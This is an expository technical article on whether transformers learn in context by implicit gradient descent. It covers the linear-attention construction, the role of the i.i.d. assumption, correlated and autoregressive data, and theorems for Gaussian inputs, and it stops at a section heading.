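# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent: the independence assumption and what happens when data are correlated

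## In-context learning, linear attention and independent data

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can learn a new task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. According to an influential hypothesis, they do this by gradient descent, the same procedure that trained them. The hypothesis is based on an exact result that a single attention layer without its softmax function can output the same prediction as a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The proofs that such predictions are accurate assume that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution common to all tasks. In text and measurements over time, each word or reading depends on earlier ones, so these proofs do not establish that the predictions are accurate for such data.

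### Where the idea comes from

In-context learning is when a model uses examples or earlier observations in its prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. It became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces a prompt from the GPT-3 paper that pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer" on one line and gives only "cheese" on the next, which the model should translate into French. GPT-3's developers described in-context learning as part of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In their account, training adjusts the weights in a slow outer loop, and in-context learning is the fast inner loop within a single prompt.

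Translation is a poor test of whether anything is learned in that inner loop, because the example may only indicate which familiar task applies. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this ambiguity by using regression instead of language. For each prompt, they drew a new random weight vector in 20 dimensions and some inputs, and labelled each input with its inner product with the weight vector. They then trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch to predict each label from the pairs before it. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples, the fewest from which least squares recovers the weights exactly, and 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation could not explain this accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of around 0.2.

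The experiment did not explain what procedure the network used. Late in 2022, two groups independently proposed that it was gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) stated the general hypothesis that the forward pass, the computation from input to output, includes gradient-based optimisation of a loss built from the data in the prompt. A network that does this is an in-context optimiser, which several papers call a "mesa-optimiser". Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, the other group, had used several transformer layers to build one gradient step, whereas von Oswald and colleagues needed only one layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain a limited part of a complex process.

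Regression is still the standard test bed, and most studies that use it assume independent examples. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, describe this assumption as the usual simplification in the literature, one that makes analysis easier but does not match real datasets.

### Tokens and attention

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and vectors of numbers in the regression experiments. The prompt is the whole sequence. For regression, it consists of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, followed by the query, an input $x_q$ without a label. Garg and colleagues fed inputs and labels to the network as alternating tokens. von Oswald and colleagues mostly combined each pair into one token and put a zero where the query's label would go.

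Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. The layer multiplies each token by three trained matrices, which yields a query vector $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (Every token has a query vector, so the term is wider than the query at the end of a regression prompt.) Leaving out a scaling constant, the output at position $t$ under ordinary softmax attention is

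$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j\cdot q_t)} .$$

The inner product $k_i\cdot q_t$ scores how well token $i$ matches the current one. The exponential sharpens the differences between scores, and the division makes the weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Linear attention omits both operations:

$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(k_i\cdot q_t)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q_t .$$

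Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, so the second token's value contributes nothing and the third's is subtracted from the first's.

Researchers first wanted this version because of the right-hand form, where the bracket is a matrix of fixed size and each new token only adds a term to it. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used this to build a "linear transformer" whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while that of softmax attention grows with its square. Their version also passes the key and query vectors through a further function and keeps a normalising division, both of which most theory of in-context learning drops along with the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers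 Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linearised attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another. On this reading, a model can learn while its trained matrices stay fixed, because the bracketed matrix is a second, temporary set of weights that the prompt fills in. Von Oswald and colleagues built on that equivalence.

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that softmax makes it possible to pick one item sharply out of a large store, and that the basic linear transformer, which lacks softmax, performs well below the ordinary kind in practice. Theorists accept the weaker performance because they can solve the linear case. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) still replaces softmax with linear attention and uses linear regression as the task.

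### Risk and one gradient step

A linear model with weights $u$ predicts the label of $x$ as $u\cdot x$. Its empirical risk is its average loss over the examples actually seen, which in this setting means the squared error over the prompt, with a conventional factor of one half:

$$\hat R(u)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

The expected risk replaces the sum by an average over all the examples that the same task could produce,

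$$R(u)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot x-y)^2\big].$$

The empirical risk $\hat R$ can be computed by arithmetic from any list of pairs in the prompt. The expected risk, which matters for a new query, requires a probability distribution to be defined. Training uses a third average, adjusting the transformer's matrices to reduce the prediction error over many prompts, each with its own task. "Minimising an empirical risk in context" refers to reducing $\hat R$ within one prompt, after training has finished.

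Gradient descent lowers $\hat R$ by moving $u$ against the slope. One step of size $\eta$ from a starting point $u_0$ gives

$$u_1=u_0-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_0\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

From $u_0=0$ the prediction for the query becomes

$$u_1\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

The one-step predictor adds up the labels, each weighted by an inner product between its input and the query. A linear attention layer with suitable matrices computes the same sum.

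The quality of the gradient step depends on the step size $\eta$. For one-dimensional inputs of 1 and 2 with labels of 2 and 4, the true weight is 2. A step of size 0.1 from zero reaches only 0.5, while a step of size 0.4 lands exactly on 2, because 0.4 is one divided by the average squared input, 2.5. If the inputs are instead 10 and 20 with the same true weight, a step of size 0.4 overshoots to 200. In several dimensions, one step size rarely suits every direction. Preconditioning addresses this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix, ideally the inverse covariance of the inputs, so that one step lands near the minimum. A trained linear attention layer stores its step size or matrix in fixed weights, so it uses the same one for every prompt.

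### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Random draws are independent if knowing the outcome of some of them doesn't help predict the others. They are identically distributed if they all follow the same distribution. Draws with both properties, such as repeated rolls of one die, are called i.i.d. If a fair die is swapped for a loaded one halfway through, the rolls are still independent but no longer share a distribution. Noon temperatures over a week in July have nearly the same distribution each day, but they are not independent, because a hot Monday makes a hot Tuesday more likely.

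Exchangeability is a weaker condition. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability, so the order of the observations carries no information. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) points out that all i.i.d. sequences are exchangeable. The converse is false, and time series are generally not exchangeable.

Draws can be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probability, without being independent. Suppose one urn holds 90% red balls and 10% blue, and another holds 10% red and 90% blue. Somebody secretly picks an urn by a coin toss and draws from it repeatedly, putting the ball back each time. The first ball is red with probability 0.5. After one red ball, the next is red with probability 0.82, because the first draw is evidence about which urn was picked. The draws are therefore not independent,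 but they are exchangeable. For example, red, red, blue has probability 0.045, and so does red, blue, red. Now suppose that a machine releases the balls instead, starting with either colour at even odds and repeating the previous colour with probability 0.9. Red, red, blue still has probability 0.045, but red, blue, red has probability 0.005. These draws are not exchangeable, and a prediction of the next ball should use the colour of the last one.

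A regression prompt resembles the urn. The task, meaning the unknown rule behind one prompt, plays the part of the urn, and the examples are i.i.d. once the task is given. With $z_i$ for the pair $(x_i,y_i)$ and $w$ for the task,

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\int p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid w)\,dw .$$

By a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1931, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses this theorem to connect next-token prediction with inference about a hidden parameter. The "independent examples" of in-context learning theory are likewise independent only given the task. If they were unconditionally independent, they would be useless in a prompt because they would carry no information about the query's label.

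Attention suits independent data because it computes a sum, which is the same in any order. Chang and Mehta (2025), in *Dual Filter*, describe how shuffling the past data leaves a transformer's prediction unchanged, and contrast this symmetry with the time order of a model whose hidden state evolves. Order can still affect the prediction if each token encodes its position or contains the previous token.

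### Four kinds of data

Independent input-label pairs are the setting of most of the theory:

$$y_i=w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad x_i\ \text{i.i.d.},$$

with a fresh $w$ for each prompt and with $\varepsilon_i$ as noise, which may be zero. In most of the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues a prompt held ten examples without noise, and each input had ten coordinates spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Some recent work relaxes part of this. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) includes a setting with a new random rotation for each prompt, but within a prompt the inputs and the query are still i.i.d.

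The inputs may also be correlated while the rule for the labels stays as it was. Letey and colleagues keep $y_i=w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i$ and let inputs at positions $a$ and $b$ of the prompt depend on each other:

$$\mathbb E\big[x_a x_b^{\top}\big]=K_{ab}\,I_d/d ,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs and $I_d$ the identity matrix. If $K$ is the identity, the inputs are independent. In their experiments $K_{ab}=\exp(-|a-b|/\xi)$, so the correlation fades with distance at a rate that the length $\xi$ sets. With $\xi=10$, neighbouring inputs have a correlation of about 0.9 and inputs thirty places apart one of 0.05. The successive frames of a film, each with a label that depends on that frame alone, would be data of roughly this type. The query can be independent of the examples or correlated with them too, and Letey and colleagues treat the two cases separately.

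An autoregressive sequence has no separate labels. Each observation comes from the one before:

$$x_{t+1}=W x_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

The task is now the matrix $W$, and each observation is both the label for the previous one and the input for the next. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws a $W$ with all its eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so that the effect of any one disturbance dies away, and starts the sequence at zero. Unlike in regression, where the task determines only the labels, $W$ also determines how the inputs are distributed, so their distribution changes with the task.

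Finally, the observations may show only part of what drives them:

$$h_{t+1}=A h_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad x_t=C h_t+\delta_t ,$$

where $h_t$ is the latent state, an unobserved variable that evolves over time, and $\delta_t$ is measurement noise. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers both on sequences that reveal the whole state and on sequences that reveal only a low-dimensional projection of it. Consider a car whose position is on record but whose speed is not. One position does not determine the next, two give an estimate of the speed, and with noisy measurements a longer record helps further. The classical approach to such data is filtering, which computes the distribution of the current latent state given all observations so far; for linear systems with Gaussian noise the Kalman filter does this exactly.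 If the state can take only finitely many values and the observations come from a finite vocabulary, the model is a hidden Markov model. Chang and Mehta specify one by a starting distribution and two tables of probabilities, one for moving between states and one for the token that each state emits.

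## How one linear attention layer computes a gradient step

A linear attention layer performs the same arithmetic on all four kinds of data, regardless of how the numbers were generated. With suitable weight matrices, that arithmetic is one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues give such matrices in the proof of their Proposition 1.

### From new weights to new labels

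Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear model. An attention layer holds no such model and can only add something to each token, so the derivation first rewrites the gradient step as a change to the data. If the step moves the weights from $u_0$ to $u_1=u_0+\Delta u$, it changes the prediction for any input $x$ by

$$\Delta u\cdot x=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_0\cdot x_i-y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

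After the step, the error on example $j$ is

$$(u_0+\Delta u)\cdot x_j-y_j=u_0\cdot x_j-(y_j-\Delta u\cdot x_j).$$

The right-hand side is the error of the old weights $u_0$ on an adjusted label. A network can therefore keep $u_0$ fixed and subtract $\Delta u\cdot x_j$ from each label, which gives the same errors as changing the weights by $\Delta u$.

### The matrices

Each example becomes one token $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$, with the label below the input. The query's token is $(x_q,-u_0\cdot x_q)$, which holds the initial prediction with its sign reversed. The layer multiplies its attention sum by a fourth trained matrix, the projection $P$, and adds the result to the token:

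$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+P\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i\cdot q_j)\,v_i .$$

For labels that are single numbers, the matrices of the construction are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\u_0^{\top}&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{n}\,I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score $k_i\cdot q_j$ is the inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$. The value matrix erases the input and writes the initial model's error into the label's place, which makes $v_i=(0,\;u_0\cdot x_i-y_i)$. Substituting these into the update gives

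$$P\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i\cdot q_j)\,v_i=\Big(0,\;\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_0\cdot x_i-y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j)\Big)=(0,\;-\Delta u\cdot x_j).$$

Each example's label thus becomes $y_j-\Delta u\cdot x_j$, as the gradient step requires. The query's last entry becomes $-(u_0+\Delta u)\cdot x_q$, and reversing its sign gives the updated model's prediction.

For the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a gradient step of size 0.4 from zero gives the weight 2, so the prediction for a query of 3 is 6. In the attention layer, the query's scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The sum of scores times values is $-6-24=-30$. Multiplying by $\eta/n=0.2$ gives −6, and reversing the sign gives 6. The same layer also changes the examples' labels from 2 and 4 to 0, because the weight 2 fits both examples exactly.

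The construction makes three simplifications. It drops the softmax, assumes that each token already contains both an input and its label, and lets only the examples, not the query, supply keys and values. The last restriction is unnecessary if the initial weights are zero, because the query's value is then also zero and adds nothing to the sum. With other initial weights, the query would add a term that the gradient does not contain. Von Oswald and colleagues found that layers whose training starts from small weights meet the zero-weight condition in practice.

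Other matrices compute the same gradient step. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ affect the output, and multiplying one product by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Anyone who compares a trained layer with the construction has to correct for these equivalent choices first.

### An identity that holds for any numbers

The derivation does not use probability, so the gradient step and the attention layer agree whether the examples are independent, correlated or arbitrary. If the labels in the example are changed from 2 and 4 to 2 and −5, which no sensible rule connects to the inputs, both predict −4.8 for the query.

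The two computations also agree when the prediction is bad. With the earlier inputs of 10 and 20, the same step overshoots to a weight of 200, and both computations predict 600 for a query of 3, where the correct answer is 6. The step raises the empirical risk from 500 to about 4.9 million. The identity alone therefore does not support the claim that the layer is "minimising an empirical risk in context", which also requires a step size that suits the prompt.

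Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as its initial weights plus unnormalised attention over its training examples, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. This equivalence holds for any vectors. They trace the algebra to work on the perceptron by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964 and present none of the mathematics as new.

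A similar identity holds well beyond regression. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) considers an attention layer followed by an ordinary neural network. It proves that removing part of the prompt leaves the output exactly unchanged if a suitable rank-one matrix (a column vector times a row vector) is added to the network's first-layer weights. This holds for practically any prompt and any weights, including untrained ones. The effect of successive tokens can also be written as gradient descent, but Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additive updates has that form for a suitably chosen linear loss. Calling the updates gradient descent therefore tells us little unless we specify the loss. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues is informative because its loss is the squared error on the prompt's own examples. Dherin and colleagues recover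 the same loss for linear attention with particular weights.

Whether the prediction is any good is a separate question. Suppose that the labels follow a linear rule without noise, $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and that the initial weights are zero. The one-step prediction is then

$$u_1\cdot x_q=\eta\,w^{\top}\hat\Sigma\,x_q,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top},$$

while the correct answer is $w^{\top}x_q$. The prediction is accurate if $\eta\hat\Sigma$ is close to the identity matrix, at least in the directions that matter for the query. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ changes with every prompt, but the layer's step size is fixed once training ends. Some assumption has to ensure that $\hat\Sigma$ stays near a value that training could anticipate, and independence enters the argument at this point.

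How the examples were generated matters for the same reason. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) could be independent draws from a rule that doubles its input, or they could come from the series 1, 2, 4, with each term labeled by the next. Given 4 as the query, the layer predicts 8 in both cases. For the series, 8 is correct if the terms keep doubling, but the next term is 7 if the differences grow by one each time.

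### What happens if the softmax stays

Softmax turns the scores of 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer returns a weighted average of the labels, about 3.9. Rescaling cannot fix this, because for a query of 0 the layer weights the two labels equally and returns 3, while a linear model without an intercept must predict 0.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head, meaning one set of key, query and value matrices, could not match the gradient step. Two heads came much closer, but not as close as linear attention. For small scores $s$, the exponential in softmax is roughly $1+s$, and the constant 1 produces the unwanted average. A second head can subtract this average, leaving the part linear in $s$. The trained weights showed this pattern, with off-diagonal entries that nearly cancelled between the two heads.

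Softmax attention can be proved to match gradient descent for long prompts, but the proofs rely on assumptions about how the data are generated. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, show that for independent Gaussian tokens with mean zero, softmax attention approaches a linear function of the query as the prompt grows, and they bound the gap at finite lengths. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, allow dependence between tokens but require the process to be stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and ergodic (long-run averages converge to their expected values), with an elliptical distribution such as a Gaussian. In the limit of an infinitely long prompt, a softmax head can then match the direction of one gradient step on the expected risk. This limit depends only on the distribution of a single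 token, but dependence between tokens slows convergence to it. The bound on the mean squared gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, with a factor that is 1 for independent tokens and larger for dependent ones. Linear attention matches a gradient step exactly at every prompt length, and that step is on the risk computed from the actual prompt.

### Do trained layers use this computation?

Training may not find suitable matrices even though they exist. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on their regression prompts, with new tasks at every step. For comparison, they built a layer from the construction and tuned its only free parameter, the step size, on 10,000 tasks.

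The trained layer's loss fell from about 0.40 to about 0.20 and stayed there, matching the loss of the tuned gradient step. Both results are fairly poor, because ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions determine the weights exactly, so least squares would have had no error. The remaining loss comes from taking only one step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for independent examples, one preconditioned step is the best that a single linear attention layer can do.

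Equal losses could still hide different procedures, so von Oswald and colleagues compared the two layers in several further ways:

- **Implied weights.** Each layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its derivative with respect to the query is the weight vector that the layer has in effect fitted. Over 10,000 new tasks, the cosine similarity between the two layers' weight vectors was close to 1.
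- **Interpolation.** They rescaled the trained matrices to remove the arbitrary constant and averaged them with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as both originals, and the rescaled matrices visibly matched the construction.
- **Rescaled inputs.** They tested the layers on inputs from narrower and wider ranges than the interval from −1 to 1 used in training. On wider ranges the loss of the trained layer rose steeply, and the loss of the gradient step rose with it, because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones.
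- **Repetition.** Applying either layer many times in a row made the predictions diverge. After they multiplied each update by 0.75, both losses fell steadily and equally over 50 repetitions.

Of these results, the rescaling one is the strongest evidence of the match, because the trained layer fails where a gradient step with a fixed step size should fail. The match requires enough variety in the training tasks. Layers trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, while layers trained on several thousand aligned almost perfectly.

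Full transformers behave differently from a linear attention layer on rescaled data. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer softmax transformers on noiseless polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.62 when the coefficients ranged up to 3, and 27 when they ranged up to 10. Least squares remained exact at every scale. When all labels grow tenfold, a linear attention layer that starts from zero weights multiplies its prediction by ten, so its squared error grows by a factor of 100. The transformers' error grew by a factor of about three million. Part of the cause is a final normalisation step that caps the size of the output, but models trained without it failed in much the same way, and so did models with linear attention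 in place of softmax. The close agreement with gradient descent that small linear models show on unfamiliar scales therefore does not carry over to the standard architecture.

### Deeper models and curvature

Stacking $K$ of these layers gives $K$ steps of gradient descent, because each layer replaces the labels with the remaining errors and the next layer takes a gradient step on those errors. The deeper linear models that von Oswald and colleagues trained outperformed the same number of gradient descent steps, so they were doing more than this construction.

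The improvement came from a change to the inputs. The construction above leaves $x_j$ untouched, but the same attention head can also replace it by

$$x_j\leftarrow\Big(I-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)x_j ,$$

where $\gamma$ is one further trained number. Von Oswald and colleagues call gradient descent with this addition GD++. The matrix in the sum describes the curvature of the risk. Along a direction with a large eigenvalue the risk rises steeply, so the step size has to be small, and progress along directions with small eigenvalues is then slow. The replacement turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues much more than small ones.

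For prompts of 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, and their trained model had $\gamma=0.099$. By the formula, this $\gamma$ compresses the range to between about 0.095 and 1.5, which reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest (for a single matrix, the condition number) from about 80 to about 16. GD++ closely matched a model that applied one layer twice. It also matched a model with five different layers, whose loss was near zero, once GD++ had a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer.

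A single layer applies a fixed correction, stored in its weights during training. In a deeper model $\gamma$ is stored too, but the matrix it multiplies comes from the prompt, so the correction adapts to the inputs. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that the number of steps GD++ needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, while for plain gradient descent it grows with the condition number itself. They class GD++ as a second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature as well as slope.

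Deeper softmax transformers also go beyond plain gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, read out a prediction after every layer and compared the sequence with known algorithms. The best match was the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of the curvature matrix $S$ by the rule

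$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k .$$

In one dimension, this rule squares the remaining fraction of the error at each iteration. In the example with inputs of 1 and 2, a gradient step of size 0.1 leaves 75% of the error in the weight, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes 16 steps. Newton's method, starting from the same 75%, takes four iterations. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer made roughly as much progress as three Newton iterations, and that the models could also handle inputs with a high condition number.

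Fu and colleagues offered this as evidence against the gradient descent hypothesis. It is evidence against plain gradient descent in deep models, but GD++ reaches a similar speed by adding a curvature correction to gradient steps. They cite the GD++ result in support of their own claim. In both accounts, the network fits a linear model to the prompt and improves the fit step by step.

### The wider hypothesis

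Von Oswald and colleagues intended regression as a test case for a broader hypothesis about transformers trained on autoregressive tasks, in which the model predicts each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. Under this hypothesis, the loss that the transformer builds from its prompt would also be autoregressive.

The construction requires tokens that each contain an input and its label. Ordinary sequences don't arrive in this form, so the network must first join them. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can copy a label into the token of the input before it, provided that the tokens encode their positions. They then trained two-layer models on prompts in which inputs and labels alternate. These models reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the output of the first layer began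 to depend strongly on the neighbouring token, as it would if that layer had started to copy. Training succeeded only with softmax in the first layer, so softmax seems to help with the copying even though it spoils the gradient step.

The hypothesis also has to cover nonlinear rules. If a feed-forward network first transforms the inputs into features, the attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. A trained model of this kind fitted sine waves about as well as a comparable network whose last layer took an explicit gradient step.

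Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. They leave noisy data and regularisation to later work, and allow that gradient descent may be only one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning. Their main experiments also differ from the setting of the hypothesis, because the examples in each prompt were independent and training penalised only the error on the query, whereas autoregressive training penalises the error at every position. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues studied sequences later in 2023.

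## What the independence assumption contributes

To prove that a gradient step on the prompt predicts well, theorists add several assumptions about the data, which they usually call "i.i.d. examples" collectively. Only some of these assumptions concern independence, and real data can violate one while satisfying the rest.

### From a gradient step to an accurate prediction

The construction in the previous section scores each example by the plain inner product of its input with the query. A layer can also store a fixed matrix $G$ in its key and query weights, so that it computes

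$$\hat y_q=x_q^{\top}G\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Big).$$

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero weights, with the step size absorbed into $G$. As with the plain version, the equivalence is exact for any numbers in the prompt.

The next premise is that a single linear rule with weights $w$ produced all the labels, up to noise. Substituting $y_i=w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i$ gives

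$$\hat y_q=x_q^{\top}G\,\Big(\hat\Sigma\,w+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i x_i\Big).$$

The probabilistic assumption is that averages over the prompt converge as the prompt grows. For inputs with mean zero, $\hat\Sigma$ then approaches the input covariance $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}]$, and the noise term vanishes if the noise is uncorrelated with the inputs. The prediction therefore tends to $x_q^{\top}G\,\Sigma\,w$, which equals the correct value $x_q^{\top}w$ for every task and query only if $G=\Sigma^{-1}$. In the earlier example with inputs of 1 and 2, this inverse was the step size of 0.4.

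The layer's error approaches that of the best predictor as the prompt grows, provided three premises hold. First, every prompt must come from a distribution with the same $\Sigma$, since $G$ cannot change after training. Second, training must find a matrix close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Third, $w\cdot x_q$ must be the best available prediction, so the prompt must hold no further information about the query's label, for instance in the noise of neighbouring examples.

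### Theorems for independent Gaussian inputs

In mid-2023, three groups proved versions of this result for a single linear attention layer trained to minimize the expected squared error of its prediction for the query's label. All three assumed independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero and the same covariance in every prompt.

Ahn and colleagues identified the best weights for noiseless labels and tasks $w$ with a standard Gaussian distribution. If each training prompt has $N$ examples, the best matrix is

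$$G=\Big(\Sigma+\frac1N\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}\,I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the input variances. The two extra terms vanish as $N$ grows, which leaves $\Sigma^{-1}$. In short prompts $\hat\Sigma$ varies a lot, and the extra terms then shorten the step, much as a regulariser would. With 20-dimensional inputs, identity covariance and 20 examples per prompt, $G$ is 20/41 of the identity, so the layer takes about half of the full step. Ahn and colleagues characterised this minimum but did not show that training reaches it.

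Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) supplied that part of the argument for the same setting in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss over infinitely many prompts. The loss is not convex, so training could fail to reach the global minimum. They proved that gradient flow converges to the global minimum, with the matrix $G$ above, if the initial weights are small enough and have a particular balanced form.

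They also bounded the error of the trained layer on a new prompt of $n$ examples. For noiseless linear labels, averaged over tasks, the squared error is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}+\frac{(1+2d+d^2\kappa)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $\Sigma$. The error thus falls in proportion to $1/n$ until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the training prompts. In the 20-dimensional case, a layer that trained on prompts of 20 examples predicts only 20/41 of the correct value even on an endless prompt, which leaves a squared error of 26% of the labels' variance. Training on prompts of 200 examples lowers this floor to 0.9%.

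As both lengths grow, the trained layer approaches the error of the best linear predictor, even if the new prompt does not follow a linear rule. This holds for any joint distribution of inputs and labels with the same Gaussian inputs and finite moments, but the proof still requires the pairs within the prompt to be independent.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allowed Gaussian noise in the labels, which makes ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) the best possible predictor. They showed that the training loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge weights. The layer cannot make this distance zero, because ridge regression inverts a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, while the layer's implied weights are at most quadratic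 in the examples. For standard Gaussian inputs and tasks, the closest weights it can produce are those given by one step of gradient descent. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and tasks with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, they are those given by one step with $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the preconditioner. The theorems describe only the minimum of the loss and do not prove that training converges or give an error rate.

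Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rule with random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. With standard Gaussian inputs, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model, as long as rotating the inputs or reversing the sign of the function doesn't change the distribution of functions. They concluded that the distribution of the inputs affects the learned procedure more than the distribution of the labels does.

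The best single step can still be far from the best possible prediction. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, give the exact error for noiseless labels, identity covariance and training prompts of the same length as the test prompt. As a fraction of the labels' variance, it is

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}.$$

In 20 dimensions, the error is 51% with 20 examples and 34% with 40. Reducing it to 1% takes about 2,080 examples, whereas least squares needs only 20 to be exact.

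### Where independence enters the calculation

The formula for $G$ can be derived in a way that isolates the role of independence. Suppose that the labels are noiseless, that $w$ is standard Gaussian and independent of the inputs, and that the query is independent of the examples. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives

$$G=\mathbb E[\hat\Sigma]\;\big(\mathbb E[\hat\Sigma^2]\big)^{-1},\qquad \hat\Sigma^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}x_jx_j^{\top}.$$

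The double sum has $n(n-1)$ terms that pair two different examples. If the examples are independent, each of these terms averages to $\Sigma^2$. The other $n$ terms pair an example with itself, and for Gaussian inputs they produce the $1/N$ corrections in the formula of Ahn and colleagues. If the examples are dependent, the terms for different examples average to something else, so the best $G$ changes, but the layer still takes one preconditioned gradient step.

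Li and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They assume that any product of an odd number of entries from the inputs and the task averages to zero, and that the noise is independent of both and has the same symmetry. Under these assumptions, the best linear attention layer has the same expected error as the best single step of preconditioned gradient descent. A Gaussian sequence of inputs with mean zero satisfies the first assumption however strongly the inputs are correlated with each other, if the task is a Gaussian vector with mean zero that is independent of them.

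When labels follow a fixed linear rule, the best layer takes a gradient step even without the independence assumption. But there are four ways that step can fail to give an accurate prediction.

### One pair repeated

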